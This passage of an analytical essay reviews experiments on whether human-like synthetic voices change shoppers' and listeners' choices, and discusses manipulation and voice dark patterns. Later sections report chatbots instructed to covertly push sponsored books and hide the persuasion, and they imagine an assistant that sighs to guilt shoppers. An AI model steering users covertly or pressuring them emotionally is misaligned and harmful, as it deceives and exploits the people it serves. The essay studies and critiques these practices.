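If rigidity causes much of the load, an assistant that converses more like a person should leave shoppers with more attention for prices. They should then buy fewer upgrades, contrary to what marketers and their critics tend to expect. If ephemerality causes most of the load, a more human-like assistant will make little difference, because shoppers still can't look back at a spoken price. Park and colleagues leave the question open. They mention an unpublished study in which people with more experience of voice assistants showed a stronger upgrading effect, so the effect probably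 won't disappear just because people get used to the technology.

A screen could matter more than a better voice. If a device such as the Echo Show displays both prices while the assistant talks, shoppers don't have to remember them. Shoppers may still miss the prices if they are looking away from the screen, for example while cooking.

Talking to a machine still takes effort, even with newer systems. Lee, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *MAESTRO*, had 33 people book cinema tickets by both text and voice with an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Voice made it easier for people to say what they wanted, but delays and turn-taking added to their mental burden. That burden can't be due only to speech disappearing once it's heard, since the options stayed on screen in both modes. The experiment measured whether people got bookings that met their requirements, not whether they spent more.

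There are also experiments on persuasion by fluent spoken AI, but they concern opinions. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people talked aloud with a language model about the merits of feminism. Even when the model had no instructions to take a side, people's opinions shifted in favour of feminism. Everyone used speech, so the experiment can't show whether text would have had the same effect. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) includes both text and audio conversations, and in both formats the AI changed people's minds more than control conversations did. But only 24 people used audio, and they could read a transcript as they talked, which removes most of the ephemerality of speech. None of these experiments offered people a cheaper and a more expensive version of the same product, so it's unknown whether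 a smoother assistant would make shoppers notice the difference in price.

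## Whether a more human-like voice changes what people choose

To test whether a more human-like voice sells more headphones, researchers have to keep the words the same, change only the voice, and record what people choose. Several recent experiments have done roughly this, with conflicting results. Where the voice affected choices, the voices being compared usually differed in speed, clarity or tone as well as, or instead of, human-likeness. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of older research in which people usually liked human-like voices better and often trusted them more, but the effects on behaviour were also inconsistent.

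### Two meals in two voices

Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva (2024), in *Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making*, tested whether a voice can affect which of two similar meals people choose. First, 50 people rated three synthetic male voices: Joey, an older concatenative voice from Amazon, and two neural voices. They found both neural voices easier to understand, more pleasant and better suited to suggesting food than Joey.

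Then 101 other people listened to descriptions of four pairs of meals and chose the more appealing meal in each. One pair was grilled chicken with roasted vegetables and quinoa, and grilled cod with asparagus and wild rice. Joey read both meals to 28 people. For the other 73, Joey read one meal and a neural voice read the other. The researchers varied which meal got which voice, so a general preference for one of the meals couldn't explain the result.

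People chose the meals in the neural voices more often. Dubiel and colleagues report the size of the effect as Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (the voice and the choice are unrelated) to 1 (the voice settles the choice completely). In this case

V = √(χ² / n) = √(10.515 / 146) ≈ 0.27

where χ² measures how far the choices depart from what one would expect if the voice made no difference, and n is the number of observations. Researchers usually call a V of this size small to medium. If the table had simply counted wins for each voice, a V of 0.27 would mean that the neural voice won about 63 or 64 times out of 100. The actual table sorted people by how many of their four choices went to each voice, so that figure is only a rough guide.

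It's odd that n is 146 when only 73 people heard both kinds of voice. The test apparently counts each person twice, once for the meals they chose in a neural voice and once for those they chose in Joey's. The second count adds no information, because someone who picked the neural voice three times must have picked Joey once. If the test does count people twice, counting each person once would leave V unchanged but halve χ², and the published result (p ≈ 0.03) would no longer be statistically significant.

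Afterwards, participants rated how much seven factors had influenced them. The way the assistant presented the meals had the lowest average rank, well below the ingredients, and Dubiel and colleagues suggest that people underestimate how much a voice influences them. But the participants may have been right, because the voice would still belong near the bottom of the list even if it determined a quarter of their choices and the food determined the rest. People who heard two different voices also rated the presentation as more important than people who heard only Joey did, so some of them may have noticed the voice's influence.

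### Speed, pitch and clarity

Joey spoke at 100 words a minute, and the neural voices at 150 and 180. Dubiel and colleagues cite research in which people remembered speech best at around 180 words a minute, so the meals Joey described may have been harder to take in and compare. The slow pace may also have bored some listeners.

Joey's voice also had a lower average pitch, at 93 Hz against 122 and 133 Hz for the neural voices, and its pitch varied much less. Pitch can affect decisions without any change in human-likeness. PsyPost's *Voice pitch influences who we trust with money* describes games in which listeners preferred partners with higher-pitched voices and sent them more money.

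The experiment therefore shows, at most, that people favoured a combination of qualities that included a more natural voice. The two neural voices did about equally well despite their different speeds, which is slight evidence that speed isn't the whole explanation. But speed could still explain the result, because 150 and 180 words a minute are both comfortable to listen to, while 100 is slow.

Trust isn't a very convincing explanation either. Dubiel and colleagues note that Do and colleagues, in an experiment with a virtual human, found a concatenative voice more trustworthy than a neural one. The two studies used different voices and tasks, so their results don't contradict each other. But people may well choose a meal because its description was pleasant to hear, without trusting the speaker any more.

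The obvious next experiment would be to speed Joey up and check that people understood every voice equally well, but setting clarity against human-likeness would reveal more. AI clones make this possible. The Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand Than Human Voices* (2026) reports that people in noisy conditions understood clones better than the human voices they copied. According to AIP Publishing, the result held for older listeners, for American instead of British listeners, and with a filter that imitated a cochlear implant. Clarity would be the more likely cause if shoppers in a noisy kitchen chose the clone's recommendations over the human's, and human-likeness would be if they preferred the human's despite missing a few words.

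### How 2.9% becomes "+2027.6%"

*The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports by far the largest effect. The researchers had 36 young Chinese adults use a mock shopping website while listening to female synthetic voices in Mandarin. They compared a neutral voice with authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent and uncertain ones, each at a normal or an exaggerated strength. Depending on the task, the voice was meant to get people to choose a particular product, hurry them into buying or talk them out of returning something.

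When the neutral voice presented the target product, 2.9% of people chose it. With an authoritative voice the figure was 35.3%, and with an exaggerated authoritative voice it was 61.7%. The researchers describe the last result as an increase of 2027.6%, which they get by dividing the increase by the starting value:

(61.7 − 2.9) / 2.9 = 20.276, or 2027.6%

The arithmetic is correct, but the answer depends heavily on the tiny number at the bottom. The same experiment also had people choose between pieces of information, some of them false, and the authoritative voice had a similar effect there:

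| Task | Neutral voice | Authoritative voice | Difference in percentage points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (exaggerated voice) | 2.9% | 61.7% | 58.8 | 2027.6% |
| Choosing information (normal voice) | 22.7% | 77.3% | 54.6 | 240.5% |

In both tasks, the voice persuaded a little more than half of the people. Measured as a relative increase, the shopping effect looks more than eight times as large as the effect in the other task, but only because hardly anyone chose that product to begin with.

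The percentages for shopping would fit 1, 12 and 21 choices out of 34. If so, the 2.9% represents one person. If one more person had chosen the product with the neutral voice, the relative increase would have dropped from about 2,000% to 950%, but the difference only from about 59 to 56 percentage points. A shop would also care about percentage points, since they give the number of extra sales per hundred customers.

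A difference of 59 points is still very large, and there are reasons to doubt that it would be nearly as large in a real shop. Only 2.9% of people chose the target product with the neutral version, which is suspiciously low because many more would have picked it by choosing at random among a few products. Either the product was unusually unattractive or something about the neutral version put people off.

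The other shopping results are also much smaller. An emotional voice raised people's intention to buy from 3.12 to 3.76 on a seven-point scale, and a friendly one raised it from 2.88 to 3.23. An urgent voice raised it from 3.50 to 3.74, but an exaggerated one lowered it to 3.24. The starting values all come from the same neutral voice, yet they range from 2.88 to 3.50. That spread is nearly as wide as the largest effect, so differences between the products or the listeners may have mattered as much as the tone.

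These voices also did not differ mainly in human-likeness. They all came from the same company's speech software, and a stern voice isn't more human than a neutral one. The authoritative voice was slightly slower and lower than the neutral voice, but in the meal experiment the slower, lower voice did worse, so changing speed or pitch in one direction can't always help. Most participants said they favoured passionate, enthusiastic voices for shopping, yet the authoritative voice increased choices the most. Asking shoppers which voice they like may therefore not be a good way to find out which one will influence their choices.

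Zhang and colleagues say that the voices often influenced people without their noticing. When asked afterwards, people identified the tones correctly 76% of the time, but someone can recognise that a voice is authoritative without realising that it affected their choice.

### Advice from a human-like or a machine-like voice

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues compared human-likeness more closely, but with medical advice instead of products. They gave 81 people, most of them under 35, short descriptions of a patient's symptoms. Participants chose one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence, and then heard an AI recommendation that either agreed or disagreed with them. They could then change their answer. Each person did this eight times, four with each of two voices, for a total of 648 trials.

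The human-like voice came from ElevenLabs, which makes expressive synthetic speech, and included audible breaths and the German equivalent of "um". The machine-like voice was an ordinary Microsoft voice that the researchers lowered in pitch and slowed by 5%. Both voices read the same explanations at the same loudness. They differed far less in speed than the voices in the meal experiment.

The advice itself had a strong effect. People changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials when the AI disagreed with them and in 1.2% when it agreed. Agreement also made them about one point more confident on a seven-point scale, while disagreement barely reduced their confidence. None of these effects differed detectably between the two voices.

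When participants rated the voices at the end, they found the human-like one more human, warmer, more pleasant, easier to understand and more trustworthy, but not more competent. This is another case in which people say they trust one voice more but don't rely on it more, and the competence ratings suggest a reason. People deciding whether a rash is an allergy probably care more about whether the adviser knows medicine than about whether it sounds kind.

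### What the null result can rule out

How much this null result rules out depends on the range of effects that the data allow.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues mainly tested whether the gap between the effects of agreeing and disagreeing advice was larger with the human-like voice. They measured the gap in odds (the chance that people changed their answer divided by the chance that they kept it). Their best estimate is that the gap was 3.66 times as large with the human-like voice, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 38.99, so the voice could have narrowed the gap or widened it greatly. The interval is so wide because people changed their answer only four times in the 324 trials in which the AI agreed with them, which is too few to estimate the ratio precisely.

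For shopping, it's more useful to ask how often people gave up their own choice when the AI recommended something else. The published model implies that a typical participant did so about 45% of the time with the human-like voice and 42% with the machine-like one. There were 162 such trials for each voice. If each trial counts as independent, which is a simplification because each person contributed several, the margin of error on the difference is about

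1.96 × √(0.457 × 0.543 × (1/162 + 1/162)) ≈ 0.11

or 11 percentage points. The human-like voice could therefore have made people anywhere from about 7 points less likely to about 15 points more likely to switch.

This rules out a difference anywhere near the 59 points in the Mandarin experiment, at least for these voices and this task, but not a difference of 5 points, which would be valuable to a large retailer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, an experiment would need about 1,550 independent choices for each voice, nearly ten times as many as this one had.

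The confidence ratings are more conclusive. With either voice, people were about one point more confident when the AI agreed with them than when it disagreed, and the size of this effect probably differed between the voices by less than a third of a point in either direction. A human-like voice is therefore unlikely to have made agreement much more reassuring.

Participants also rated both voices as fairly artificial. A voice that people couldn't tell from a human's might have had more effect, so the results apply more to synthetic speech with a few added breaths and hesitations than to perfect imitation.

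The medical task could have hidden an effect that would appear in a shop. Most people know little about diagnosis, and each recommendation came with reasons, such as symptoms that had started right after a large meal. People choosing headphones for fun may respond less to reasons and more to enthusiasm. But shoppers also know their own tastes far better than they know the causes of stomach pain, so they could be harder to sway with any voice.

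### Speeding up "Accept" or "Decline"

Voice assistants also ask for permission to use people's data, and how they ask could influence the answer. Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation*, tested this with 594 people in Britain. A fictional fitness app asked for information in a synthetic female voice and ended with "Please choose Decline or Accept". For some people, the voice said one of these two words 20% faster. Earlier listening tests had shown that the faster speech still sounded natural.

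The researchers expected people to choose the slower of the two words more often because it would stand out. They therefore expected more people to accept when "Decline" was sped up, and fewer when "Accept" was. The table shows how many people accepted.

| Request | Normal speed | Faster "Decline" | Faster "Accept" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low intrusion (such as gender, deleted after use) | 87.3% | 89.2% | 93.8% |
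| Medium intrusion (such as weight, kept for six months) | 39.7% | 44.3% | 55.8% |
| High intrusion (such as medical history, kept for ten years) | 25.0% | 31.8% | 23.3% |

The results did not support the prediction. None of the three rows shows a significant difference, and for the first two kinds of request, acceptance was highest when the voice rushed through "Accept". When the researchers combined the two altered versions and compared them with the normal one, the altered versions led to slightly more acceptances (p = 0.047).

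That result is weak evidence of an effect. The researchers had registered their predictions in advance, but decided to combine the groups only after seeing that people in both seemed to shift in the same direction. Leschanowsky and colleagues suggest that an uneven delivery makes people fall back on their habit of accepting, and recommend treating the finding with caution.

Acceptance depended far more on what people were giving away than on how the voice spoke. It was about 60 percentage points lower for the most intrusive request than for the least intrusive, while the altered speech changed it by 16 points at most. Even if the change of speed did affect people, speeding up "Accept" to make them decline might have made them more likely to accept. The experiment also altered only how a single voice spoke one word, which left the voice's overall human-likeness almost the same, so it tested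 the effect of small vocal changes and provides hardly any evidence about human-likeness.

### Voices that resemble the listener's own

Some experiments use a stronger vocal cue, a clone of the participant's own voice. In *Digital Lyrebirds*, Scott Schanke, Gordon Burtch and Gautam Ray had people play an investment game with an AI partner. In games of this kind, a player decides how much money to hand over, the amount is usually tripled, and the partner decides how much to give back. A player who hands over more money is therefore relying more on the partner, not just reporting more trust in it.

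The partner spoke either in a clone of the participant's voice or, according to a review on the legal site Jotwell, in a random voice. People trusted the partner significantly more when it had their own voice, and telling them it was a bot had no detectable effect on this. *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust* (Schanke, Burtch and Ray, 2022), an earlier version of the work, traced the effect to a sense of similarity. The clone led people to think of the agent as a person and to picture someone with a background similar to their own.

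A voice can therefore change what people do with money. But the comparison is between a voice like the listener's and a voice unlike it, and a stranger's voice can be just as human, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a more human-like voice. The effect of the clone also grew as the audio became clearer, but this has the same problem as the meal experiment, because clearer audio makes a voice easier to follow as well as more like the person it copies.

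A voice that resembles the consumer's may help to sell products even if it isn't a full clone. University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice. Why that’s powerful — and dangerous* (2026) describes research by Kimberly Hyun, who found that a spokesperson was more persuasive when their vocal timbre was closer to the consumer's. Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* points out that a company could make personalised advertisements from recordings of its customers' voice searches. Customers already speak to voice shopping assistants, so samples of their voices would be easy to get.

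An artificial character with a familiar person's voice doesn't automatically seem to have that person's qualities. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) tested characters with the cloned voices of people the participants knew. Participants' judgements often depended mostly on how artificial the character seemed and how badly the voice matched its appearance. The study measured impressions, not choices. A smart speaker with no visible character would avoid the mismatch, but it could still seem artificial.

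### Why the experiments disagree

One likely reason is that participants in the meal experiment heard two voices side by side, while those in the diagnosis experiment heard one at a time. Because the meal options had different voices, someone who couldn't decide between chicken and cod could choose whichever sounded nicer. In the diagnosis experiment, one voice gave four recommendations in a row, so it couldn't make one diagnosis sound better than another. It could affect people only by making them more willing to follow the AI in general.

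Most shopping assistants read out every product in the same voice, so the diagnosis experiment is the better model for them. The meal experiment is closer to a service where each brand has its own voice agent. Even without switching to a different voice, an assistant that sounded more enthusiastic about one pair of headphones than the next would give shoppers a contrast to respond to, as the Mandarin voices apparently did.

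The voice's effect could also depend on how much people care about the decision. Dubiel and colleagues used meal choices because people usually pick food without much thought, and they did not expect an effect when someone clearly prefers one option from the start. The permission experiment loosely fits this, since the largest difference was for the medium request, where people were most evenly divided. But people were also almost evenly divided when the AI contradicted their diagnoses, and the voice had no detectable effect there. That wasn't really a high-stakes test, though, because nobody was deciding about their own illness.

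Clarity explains only part of these results. The voice mattered in the meal experiment, where one voice was slow and harder to understand, and in the investment game, where clearer audio strengthened the effect. But people in the diagnosis experiment also found the human-like voice easier to understand, and it had no detectable effect on their choices. Clarity can't explain the Mandarin results either, because the authoritative voice's advantage came from its tone. *Do You Trust Your Own Voice?*, a registered design for another trust game, includes both real human and synthetic voices, so it could show whether people hand over more money to the human ones.

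Chance may explain a good part of the disagreement. The largest effect comes from the smallest experiment on choices, which had 36 participants, and the results for meals and permissions were barely statistically significant. Estimates from small experiments vary widely by chance, and those that happen to be far from zero look the most impressive. A true effect of a few percentage points could easily produce one very large result, two marginal ones and a null.

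### Real purchases

None of these participants bought a product with their own money. The Mandarin experiment, which came closest to shopping, used a mock website, and the investment game involved money but no products. The film rentals and Alibaba orders described earlier were real purchases, but those studies compared shopping with and without a voice assistant, so they can't show whether one voice leads to more purchases than another.

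To test whether a more human-like voice changes what people buy, a retailer could randomly assign customers to a plainer or a more human-like voice, keep the wording and order of products the same, and record purchases and returns. The experiment would have to be large. If 10% of customers bought the recommended headphones after hearing the plainer voice and 10.5% did after hearing the human-like one, the retailer would need about 58,000 customers for each voice to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most university laboratories could not recruit nearly that many people, but a company the size of Amazon easily could.

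## When vocal persuasion becomes manipulation

Suppose a retailer found in an experiment that giving its voice assistant a warmer voice sold more headphones. Shoppers might have bought more because the advice was easier to follow, or because the warmth made them trust bad advice. The sales figures would look the same either way, so they can't show whether the retailer treated its customers fairly.

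### Persuasion, nudging, deception and manipulation

An assistant uses rational persuasion when it truthfully says that one pair of headphones has a longer battery life than another, because it gives the shopper a reason to choose that pair. A nudge is a subtle influence that leaves people free to choose. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who introduced the term, meant influences that help people choose better, such as placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria. A shop uses the same technique for a different purpose when its assistant reads out the most profitable headphones first. Deception gives someone a false belief, such as that the headphones are waterproof when they aren't.

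Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most definitions into three broad groups, none of which fits every case well.

One group of definitions treats manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. In an influential version, *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* adds that online manipulation targets and exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. These definitions fit undisclosed sponsorship well. But nagging and guilt trips are rarely hidden, and most people would call them manipulative.

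Another family of theories treats manipulation as trickery. The manipulator gets someone to adopt a false belief, pay too much attention to something unimportant, or feel an emotion that doesn't fit the situation. This explains guilt trips, but it doesn't cover a teenager who nags for a phone, because nagging doesn't trick anyone.

The remaining group of theories treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In an early example, a patient takes a drug because refusing would upset the doctor. Most philosophers who discuss pressure accept that manipulation can take other forms.

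Some philosophers have tried to identify what all manipulation has in common. Robert Noggle argues that it works by inducing a mistake, which can include giving in against one's own better judgement. Michael Klenk argues that manipulators are careless, in that they want a result but don't care whether their method helps the other person see any reason for it.

Defenders of nudges point out that there is often no neutral way to present a choice. A voice assistant has to mention some product first and use some tone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this kind of defence with the example of a crowded subway car. A passenger on the way to a job interview can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't excuse deliberately bumping a rival candidate out of the door. Similarly, every assistant needs a tone of voice, but a company still has to justify choosing the one that makes people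 spend more.

### Dishonest anthropomorphism

Dishonest anthropomorphism is the use of human-like features to mislead people about what a machine is or what it is doing. The idea comes from *Averting Robot Eyes*, a paper on home robots and privacy by Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues (2017). Their best-known example is a robot that seems to look away from someone while a hidden camera keeps recording. *Robot Eyes Wide Shut*, by Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger, classifies such tricks and identifies the harms they can cause.

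Danaher argues in *Robot Betrayal* that people use "deception" for two different things. Danaher calls it superficial state deception when a robot suggests that it has a capacity or feeling it lacks, and hidden state deception when it conceals a capacity or function it has. An assistant that says "I love these headphones" might be engaging in superficial state deception. An assistant that offers in a friendly voice to find "the best pair for you" while ranking products by commission is engaging in hidden state deception.

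Danaher considers hidden state deception more serious than superficial state deception, which he doubts is usually deception at all. People can't look inside each other's minds, so they judge whether a friend cares about them from how the friend behaves. If a robot's behaviour is just as consistent and complete, Danaher sees no better evidence than its behaviour to show that its care is fake.

This defence doesn't protect a seller whose assistant sounds fond of a customer and then steers them to worse headphones. Such an assistant behaves inconsistently, so it fails Danaher's own test. The defence also doesn't cover an assistant that claims to have bought a suitcase, as the one in Flavián and colleagues' experiment did, because that claim is false whatever one believes about robot feelings.

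Danaher suggests judging a deceptive signal by asking whose motives it serves. Danaher calls this the "Cyrano de Bergerac" question, after the play in which Cyrano writes love letters for a better-looking man to send. The public may think similarly. In a study described in Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*, almost 500 people judged different kinds of robot deception and tended to blame the robot's developers or owners for the unacceptable kinds, especially hidden state deception.

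### Four ways to sell the same headphones

An assistant with a pleasant voice might recommend the headphones that suit a shopper best, without anyone having paid for the recommendation. Read literally, the hidden-influence definition could still count this as manipulation, because the shopper may not realise that the voice had any effect. It would also count dressing up for a job interview, an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to show that a definition can be too broad. Massimo Renzo's definition is more demanding because it includes getting people to do the right thing for the wrong reason. If designers chose the voice to stop shoppers thinking about the advice, Renzo could object even if every shopper bought the right headphones. It would be hard to object if they chose the voice because people understood it well.

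If the assistant uses the same voice but favours a sponsor without saying so, the sound hasn't changed, so the problem must lie in the advice and what the shopper believes about it. The shopper takes "I'd go for these" as a judgement of quality, when it reflects a payment. This is hidden influence, trickery and hidden state deception. It would be just as wrong in writing, and the voice makes it worse only if it makes people more likely to follow the advice. If the sponsored pair is the best one, the shopper loses no money but is still wrong about why the assistant chose it.

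A warmer tone used only for the high-margin option is a more distinctive problem for speech. The assistant could describe two pairs of headphones accurately and still sound delighted about the one that earns the shop $30 and bored by the one that earns it $10. A friend's delight usually reflects the friend's opinion, but here it reflects only the margin. One test is to imagine swapping the margins without changing the headphones. If the warmth moves to the other pair, it had nothing to do with the headphones. A warmer tone for products with better reviews would pass this test. Warmth that follows the margin closely fits Moti Gorin's definition of manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons.

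The shopper can't see the margins, and the experiments with Mandarin voices and with meals provide weak evidence that such a contrast could affect choices.

A company could also end up with a voice that sounds warmer about profitable products without anyone deciding on it. Software that tries out different tones and keeps the ones that sell could learn to do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several positions on whether this is manipulation. One can drop the requirement of intent, keep it and deny that the software manipulates anyone, or allow that software manipulates in a looser sense. One can also attribute the manipulation to designers who took too little care to prevent it. That last position seems the most useful for shopping, because a company could not excuse itself by saying that nobody meant to manipulate customers.

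Finally, suppose the shopper says no and the assistant replies, with a small sigh, "Oh. I really thought you'd like those." The hidden-influence definition doesn't cover this, because nothing is hidden. The pressure account fits better, because the sigh makes refusing slightly unpleasant, as a friend's sulking would. If the shopper feels guilty, the trickery account also applies, because declining the headphones hasn't hurt anyone. Danaher might ask how we can be sure that no one was hurt. But an assistant that sounds disappointed when someone declines an upgrade, and never when someone overpays for a cable, isn't behaving as if it cared about the shopper.

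The pressure here is slight, and many people would laugh at it. But disappointment and selective warmth are difficult to convey in a flat, mechanical voice. More expressive speech gives a company more ways to manipulate people, whether or not it uses them.

### Six properties of voice interfaces

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users into choices that serve the designer at the users' expense. Most research on dark patterns has been about screens. In *Exploring Deceptive Design Patterns in Voice Interfaces*, Owens, Gunawan and colleagues (2022) asked how speech would differ. They collected some examples, invented others, and identified six properties of voice interfaces that designers could exploit.

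| Property of voice interfaces | Example |
|---|---|
| Voice is often only one of several interfaces | A new Echo user could join Amazon Prime by voice but had to visit the website to cancel |
| It's hard to discover which commands work | A user asks which apps are installed, and the assistant suggests new ones |
| Sound fills a physical space | The speaker plays an unexplained sound, and when the user asks about it, offers to read out notifications |
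| The context is unclear | By default, Alexa often uses the same voice for its own features and for other companies' apps |
| Speech runs in a fixed order | A user asks for a particular weather app, and the assistant first offers its own forecast |
| Tone, volume and voice can vary | The assistant explains loudly how to keep a subscription and quietly how to cancel it |

Most of these tactics would work just as well with a robotic voice, so the risk comes more from speech than from sounding human. Tone is the clearest exception. A voice shared by several companies may be a partial exception, because a listener who thinks of Alexa as one character has less reason to wonder which company is speaking.

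Owens and colleagues then surveyed 93 American smart-speaker users. Each went through three of twelve short scenarios, reading the user's lines aloud and listening to a synthetic voice reply. The researchers considered half the scenarios deceptive. Participants rated those problematic 41% of the time and unproblematic 44% of the time. They rated the other scenarios "problematic" or "very problematic" only 8% of the time.

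The subscription scenario is the best test of sound alone, because one version lowered the volume for the cancellation instructions and another used the same words at a constant volume. The published percentages correspond to 9 of 24 people calling the uneven version problematic and 6 of 24 the even one, a difference that could easily be chance. One participant rated the uneven version as good because the speech was understandable. Another found it pushy, like having "an employee of the company in your house", but considered that normal when cancelling a subscription.

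Some people also heard feelings that the researchers hadn't intended. When the assistant offered its own forecast instead of opening "that app", one participant called the reply sassy and another thought it sounded almost jealous. A company could therefore produce something like the disappointed assistant by accident.

When asked about their own experience, 22 of the 93 respondents said a voice assistant had seemed to trick, manipulate or deceive them. One had asked Alexa about the best grill cleaner, and Alexa offered to order one. Answers like this show what people object to, but Owens and colleagues didn't measure how common such designs are or whether they change what people do.

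### What a chatbot can do without a voice

The e-book experiments by Salvi and colleagues show how strongly a conversation can steer people through text alone. The participants were 2,012 American adults who regularly read e-books, and the catalogue held 5,495 Kindle titles. The chatbot ran on one of five leading language models, which didn't differ significantly in persuasiveness.

Three of the five versions were the search, neutral chat and persuasive chat compared earlier. The other two also used a chatbot that tried to persuade people. In one, the researchers warned participants and labelled the promoted books "Sponsored". In the other, they instructed the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

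| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in people keeping their book after the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral wording | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
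| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

The detection score is the share of the products a person named as promoted that really were sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias. With the openly persuasive chatbot, only 22.3% of people suspected any bias, and on average 80.1% of the products they named were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives

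0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 0.179

which is the 17.9% in the table. So the low score is mostly due to people who never suspected anything, not to people who suspected the wrong books.

The warning and labels reduced the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. That doesn't mean they had no effect. From the published standard errors, the 95% margin of error on the reduction is about

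1.96 × √(2.4² + 2.5²) ≈ 6.8

percentage points, so the labels could have cut the figure by as much as 12 or 13 points or slightly increased it. The researchers also tested the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with new recruits. What the result does rule out is that these labels came anywhere near cancelling the persuasion, since more than half of the people who saw them still picked a sponsored book.

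Telling the chatbot to be subtle made it less persuasive, but people still chose sponsored books almost twice as often as with the search page, and few noticed the persuasion. A seller that cares about its reputation might accept the smaller effect to avoid being noticed.

The chatbots rarely made outright false claims, which were only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of other books. The openly persuasive chatbot wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book on average, and its descriptions were much more likely to contain superlatives and refer to the reader's tastes. It also added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot did more to play down the alternatives. This is a correlation, because the chatbot chose when to use each technique. If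 the effect is causal, a voice assistant could probably do something similar by describing cheaper headphones in a bored tone.

It's less clear whether the persuasion left people worse off. After choosing, they could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, depending on the version, with no significant differences. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had created genuine conviction. But in every version, most people gave up their book for a dollar, although the average price in the catalogue was $7.40. They may not have cared much which book they chose. The researchers also picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than the rest on average, whereas a real sponsor might pay to promote a product that wouldn't sell on its merits.

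When participants learned which books the chatbot had promoted, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasive versions, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. Hardly anyone who had used the search page changed their mind. This suggests that some people felt misled by the chatbot, though the researchers had just told them that the study was about manipulation.

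An earlier, simpler study had similar results. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), people discussed two products with a shopping assistant based on GPT-4 and then made a hypothetical purchase. The assistant had instructions to promote one product subtly, without lying. The researchers estimate that about 36% of people would have chosen differently if it had promoted the other product.

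That figure compares pushes in opposite directions. If both pushes were equally strong, each moved about 18% of people compared with no push. About 61% of participants noticed that the assistant was trying to influence them. The steering worked better on those who hadn't noticed, but it also had a significant effect on those who had.

### The reluctant seller

These chatbots pushed products hard because they were instructed to. With the neutral instructions used by Salvi and colleagues, the chatbot described sponsored and other books in much the same language. Tannenbaum (2026) argues in *ChatGPT Can't Sell* that general-purpose assistants are reluctant sellers by default and that this is probably good for buyers.

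Tannenbaum searched old conversations with OpenAI's GPT models for requests such as "which should I buy" and examined the first reply to each. Of 279 replies, 63 contained a phrase typical of a recommendation, and none contained a phrase meant to close a sale, such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". In a stricter sample of 56 people who clearly wanted to buy something, 24 replies included a recommendation, 32 included a qualification such as "it depends", and none included an attempt to close the sale.

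Results for newer models looked similar on a set of prompts that companies use to monitor their brands. GPT-5.4 used closing phrases in 9.52% of its answers to prompts that mentioned buying or booking, but in none of its answers to prompts that only asked for a recommendation.

Counting phrases is a crude measure of selling, because the persuasive chatbots in the e-book experiments could have steered most people without ever writing "add to cart". Tannenbaum also works for Aiso, a firm that tracks how AI systems present its customers' brands, and so has a commercial interest in the topic.

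The paper includes a small test of how sales instructions affect a model's replies. GPT-5-nano answered five invented shoppers, once as a general assistant and once as a responsible sales representative. It proposed a concrete next step to all five as a salesperson and to two as an assistant, but it clearly recommended the right product to only three in each role. Some replies contained offers that the facts didn't support. Five cases are far too few for a firm conclusion, but the results are consistent with the idea that the instructions matter more than the model. Shoppers can't see those instructions, so good experiences with one honest assistant are little evidence that the next will be honest, even if it sounds exactly the same.

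### The argument against human-like sales voices

Critics of human-like sales voices can put their case as an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. A human-like voice raises people's trust in an assistant for reasons unrelated to the quality of its advice.
2. People don't notice this happening.
3. The seller gains when the extra trust misleads them.
4. Therefore, a seller that uses such a voice wrongs its customers.

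The first premise goes beyond the evidence. More human-sounding voices didn't significantly raise trust in Otto, the travel assistant. In the diagnosis experiment, they raised stated trust but didn't detectably increase reliance. Michael Phillips reviewed a large body of evidence and concluded that critics of advertising have made a similar mistake by vastly overestimating its power over consumers.

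A natural voice can also make advice more useful, because people can't use advice they can't follow. This matters most to people who can't easily use a screen, such as blind shoppers, for whom a tiring voice makes a shop less accessible. LSE's article on Schmitt's research describes voice as making AI both more accessible and more persuasive. But this argument only supports making speech clear and pleasant. It doesn't justify adding audible breaths or disappointed sighs, which don't help anyone understand a price.

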